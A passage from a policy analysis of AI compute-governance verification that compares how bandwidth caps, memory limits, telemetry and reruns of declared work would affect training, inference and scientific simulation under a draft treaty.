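The text result is the least informative because the model fit on one node. Llama 2 takes up about 140 GB at 16-bit precision and the node had 160 GB of memory, so only requests, answers and background traffic needed to cross between nodes. The test confirms that a self-contained copy of a model needs little outside bandwidth, but it provides no evidence about a model spread over several nodes, which is how companies serve the largest ones. With DeepSeek's model on eight-chip servers, the experts' traffic alone can reach 28 GB/s per chip. An operator could apply the prototype's limit only around the whole group of servers that runs the model, not between those servers.

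The limit is too low there by the researchers' own estimate. They calculate that a rack of 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1 needs about 1.4 MB/s, which exceeds the 1 MB/s limit. That comes to about 5 GB an hour, two and a half times the hourly alert. In bits, the rate is 11.5 Mb/s, slightly above the default range of 1 to 10 Mb/s that they recommend elsewhere. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that their thresholds are specific to the cluster they tested and that an operator with atypical needs could negotiate a higher one, but serving a well-known model from a busy rack is not an atypical need.

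Images raise the same problem on a larger scale. The peak of 700 KB/s came from a two-chip node handling one request every two seconds. If traffic grows in proportion to the number of chips, a 72-chip pod would peak at about 25 MB/s, and newer chips would raise that further.

The training figures of 2 to 3 GB/s are probably somewhat higher than the minimum that training requires. The researchers sharded the models across both nodes, so the chips had to fetch weights from the other node as well as average gradients. An operator who kept a full copy of the model on each node would have had less traffic, but the gap between ordinary training and inference would still be very large.

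The limit worked as an alarm in the DiLoCo experiments, but they did not test it as a cap. They measured traffic without slowing anything down, though the published totals allow an estimate of a cap's effect. Ordinary training moved 10 TB at 2 GB/s, which took about 1.4 hours. At 1 MB/s, the same data would need nearly four months, and the 100 GB that DiLoCo sent would need 28 hours. If the DiLoCo run also took about 1.4 hours without a limit, the cap would have slowed it roughly twentyfold, well short of the hundredfold target. That shortfall might not matter to an inspector who can investigate every alert, but a cap meant to work without investigation would have failed in this small case.

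The tests left out research experiments, as well as reinforcement learning and scientific simulation. Companies use many of their chips for these experiments, which may look like neither a large training run nor a service for customers. The prototype's central result, that training and inference differ about 100,000-fold, therefore comes from comparing the two kinds of work already known to differ most.

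### The limits side by side

The table applies each cap to the workloads from the earlier sections. The first column of numbers gives the average rate a pod needs in each direction. The next three divide that rate by a cap to give the factor by which the cap would slow the work. The last column applies the draft treaty's bandwidth test to the same rates, as if the pods were at different sites.

| Workload | Rate needed at the pod boundary | Slowdown at 1 Mb/s (0.125 MB/s) | Slowdown at 1 MB/s | Slowdown at 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) | Needs links above 25 Gb/s (3.1 GB/s)? |
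|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-training, Llama 3.1 405B | 131 GB/s | 1 million | 130,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Low-communication pre-training, same model | 60 MB/s | 480 | 60 | none | No |
| Reinforcement learning, Kimi K2, full weights | 143 MB/s in | 1,100 | 140 | 1.1 | No |
| Reinforcement learning, Kimi K2, changed weights only | 3.4 MB/s in | 27 | 3.4 | none | No |
| Text, Llama 3.1 405B | 0.085 MB/s | none | none | none | No |
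| Text, DeepSeek-R1, 72 chips | 1.4 MB/s | 11 | 1.4 | none | No |
| Images, 72 chips, scaled up from the prototype | 25 MB/s out | 200 | 25 | none | No |
| KV cache sent between pods, DeepSeek-V3 | 59 GB/s one way | 470,000 | 59,000 | 470 | Yes |
| Rocket simulation | 5.9 GB/s | 47,000 | 5,900 | 47 | Yes |
| Turbulence simulation | 1,300 GB/s | 10 million | 1.3 million | 10,000 | Yes |

*Pods have 128 chips unless stated. The 1 Mb/s cap is Scher and Thiergart's, the 1 MB/s cap is Sarbakysh and Moskvin's, applied here to a whole pod, and the 1 Gb/s cap is Lucid Computing's. The low-communication row uses Covenant-72B's savings. The reinforcement learning rows cover only the pods that generate rollouts and assume that they keep working while new weights arrive.*

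At 1 Mb/s, both kinds of pre-training would take too long to be useful. The cap also slows a modern text service to about a tenth of its speed, so it no longer spares the work it was designed to allow. Compression might fix this. Scher and Thiergart think text could shrink to less than one bit per token, and at exactly one bit the DeepSeek-R1 rack would need 90 KB/s, just under the cap. Nobody appears to have tried this on a working service, where encryption and message formatting add data. Reinforcement learning with compressed updates would run 27 times slower, which would seriously hinder it without ruling it out.

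A cap of 1 MB/s slows the text service by less than a third, and raising the cap to 1.4 MB/s would remove the loss. Ordinary training remains infeasible. Low-communication training would be 60 times slower at 1 MB/s and about 43 times slower at 1.4 MB/s. Whether that slowdown is enough to block it depends on how many extra chips a violator could assemble. The slowdown estimate assumes that Covenant-72B's methods would work on a model more than five times as large.

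The 1 Gb/s cap does not affect text and image workloads, but it slows ordinary training a thousandfold. It also has no effect on low-communication training of a model that fits in a pod, a case that Lucid Computing treats as outside its proposal's scope.

All three caps would stop the simulations and any service that sends its KV caches between pods. An operator can usually keep the caches inside a pod, but can't do the same with a simulation of a single large system. An agreement with any of these caps would have to exempt the supercomputers and check them another way.

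The treaty's bandwidth test flags the simulations but misses low-communication training. This is tolerable for a rule that only requires registration, because the other tests cover any large group of chips in one building. A 25 Gb/s cap would slow ordinary Llama training by a factor of about 42 but would not slow low-communication training at all. A fixed set could resemble any of the columns, depending on how much bandwidth the manufacturer left between sets.

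### Adding other measurements

Since bandwidth alone doesn't separate all of these workloads, a verifier could combine it with other measurements, the simplest being pod size. If 16 H100s need two years for 10²⁴ operations, as the draft treaty estimates, then 128 need three months. One of Scher and Thiergart's pods could therefore exceed the treaty's training limit without sending any gradients across its boundary, provided the model fits. A hundredfold slowdown deters training only if the run would otherwise be long, and this one would take less than a day on the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B. Pods of 16 chips would solve this problem, but they would be too small to serve the largest models. Kimi K3 doesn't fit in their 1,280 GB of memory even at half a byte per parameter.

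Separate limits on inbound and outbound traffic allow one-way traffic such as images or KV caches, but not the two simulations, which send as much as they receive. They also don't distinguish a pod generating rollouts for reinforcement learning from one serving customers, because both receive model weights in the same way.

An hourly volume limit catches exchanges that fall between a monitor's readings. It is in effect a speed limit averaged over a long period, so a verifier can set it from the same figures. The DeepSeek-R1 rack would use about 5 GB an hour, low-communication training of Llama about 216 GB, and a Kimi K2 rollout pod about 12 GB even with compressed updates. For a pod that serves only text, a limit somewhat above 5 GB would allow the DeepSeek-R1 rack and block the other two. A pod that generates images would use up to 90 GB an hour, and a limit high enough to allow that would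 also allow the rollout pod. Loading DeepSeek-R1's 671 GB of weights would need an exemption under either limit.

A memory limit restricts what can be trained inside a single pod, which a bandwidth cap does not affect. Lucid Computing's example pod has 13.5 TB of high-bandwidth memory, enough to serve a six-trillion-parameter model and hold users' KV caches. Kimi K3's training checkpoint takes ten bytes per parameter. At that rate, the same memory could hold the training state of a model with about 1.3 trillion parameters, more than Kimi K2 has. The limit therefore prevents a single pod from training a successor to the model it serves, but not from training a smaller model that is still very capable. The pod also has enough memory for LoRA fine-tuning. A tighter limit would leave less memory for the KV caches of long conversations and large documents.

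Telemetry other than network traffic, such as power draw, heat or memory activity, could show what kind of computing the chips are doing. A verifier could record these signals during known jobs and train a classifier to recognize them later without seeing the operator's code. The classifier would struggle to detect reinforcement learning, because generating a rollout is inference and labeling it that way would be correct. Whether the rollout is part of training depends on what the operator later does with the text. Some simulations would also be hard to tell apart from training because they have similar timing and numerical precision.

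The draft treaty would let its technical body restrict numerical precision, not just observe it. A supercomputer limited to numbers of 32 bits or more could still run the turbulence code but would train models more slowly, because AI chips are fastest at low precision. The restriction would hurt simulations that use 16-bit values to save memory or that include neural networks.

Checking declared work goes further than any of these measurements because it examines the work itself. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's version, a network tap records the prompts that enter a pod and the answers that leave it. A separate cluster then reruns some of the prompts on the declared model and compares the answers. This check can distinguish one model from another, which a bandwidth cap can't do. It could also expose reinforcement learning, because the weights change with every update and the answers would gradually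 stop matching the declared model's.

The rerun can't show what a matching answer is for. An approved model can write text that a developer later uses to train a new model, and the rerun would confirm only that the approved model wrote it. Scher and Thiergart worry that synthetic data might come to dominate the cost of training, and their concern applies to this check as much as to a cap.

Rerunning work also requires much of the access that a cap was supposed to make unnecessary. Lucid Computing lists the difficulties: GPUs don't always produce identical results, developers would have to remove other sources of variation from their software, and both sides would have to trust a cluster that handles model weights and users' data. The company concedes that rerunning work offers stronger guarantees than its cap, which it presents as a first stage that operators could install sooner.

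Secret simulations are a harder problem because the operator may be unable to declare the work. The draft treaty allows sensitive facilities to have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. If the available methods can't provide enough assurance, the treaty requires the operator to switch off the AI hardware. For El Capitan, that would mean stopping the nuclear stockpile simulations it was built to run.
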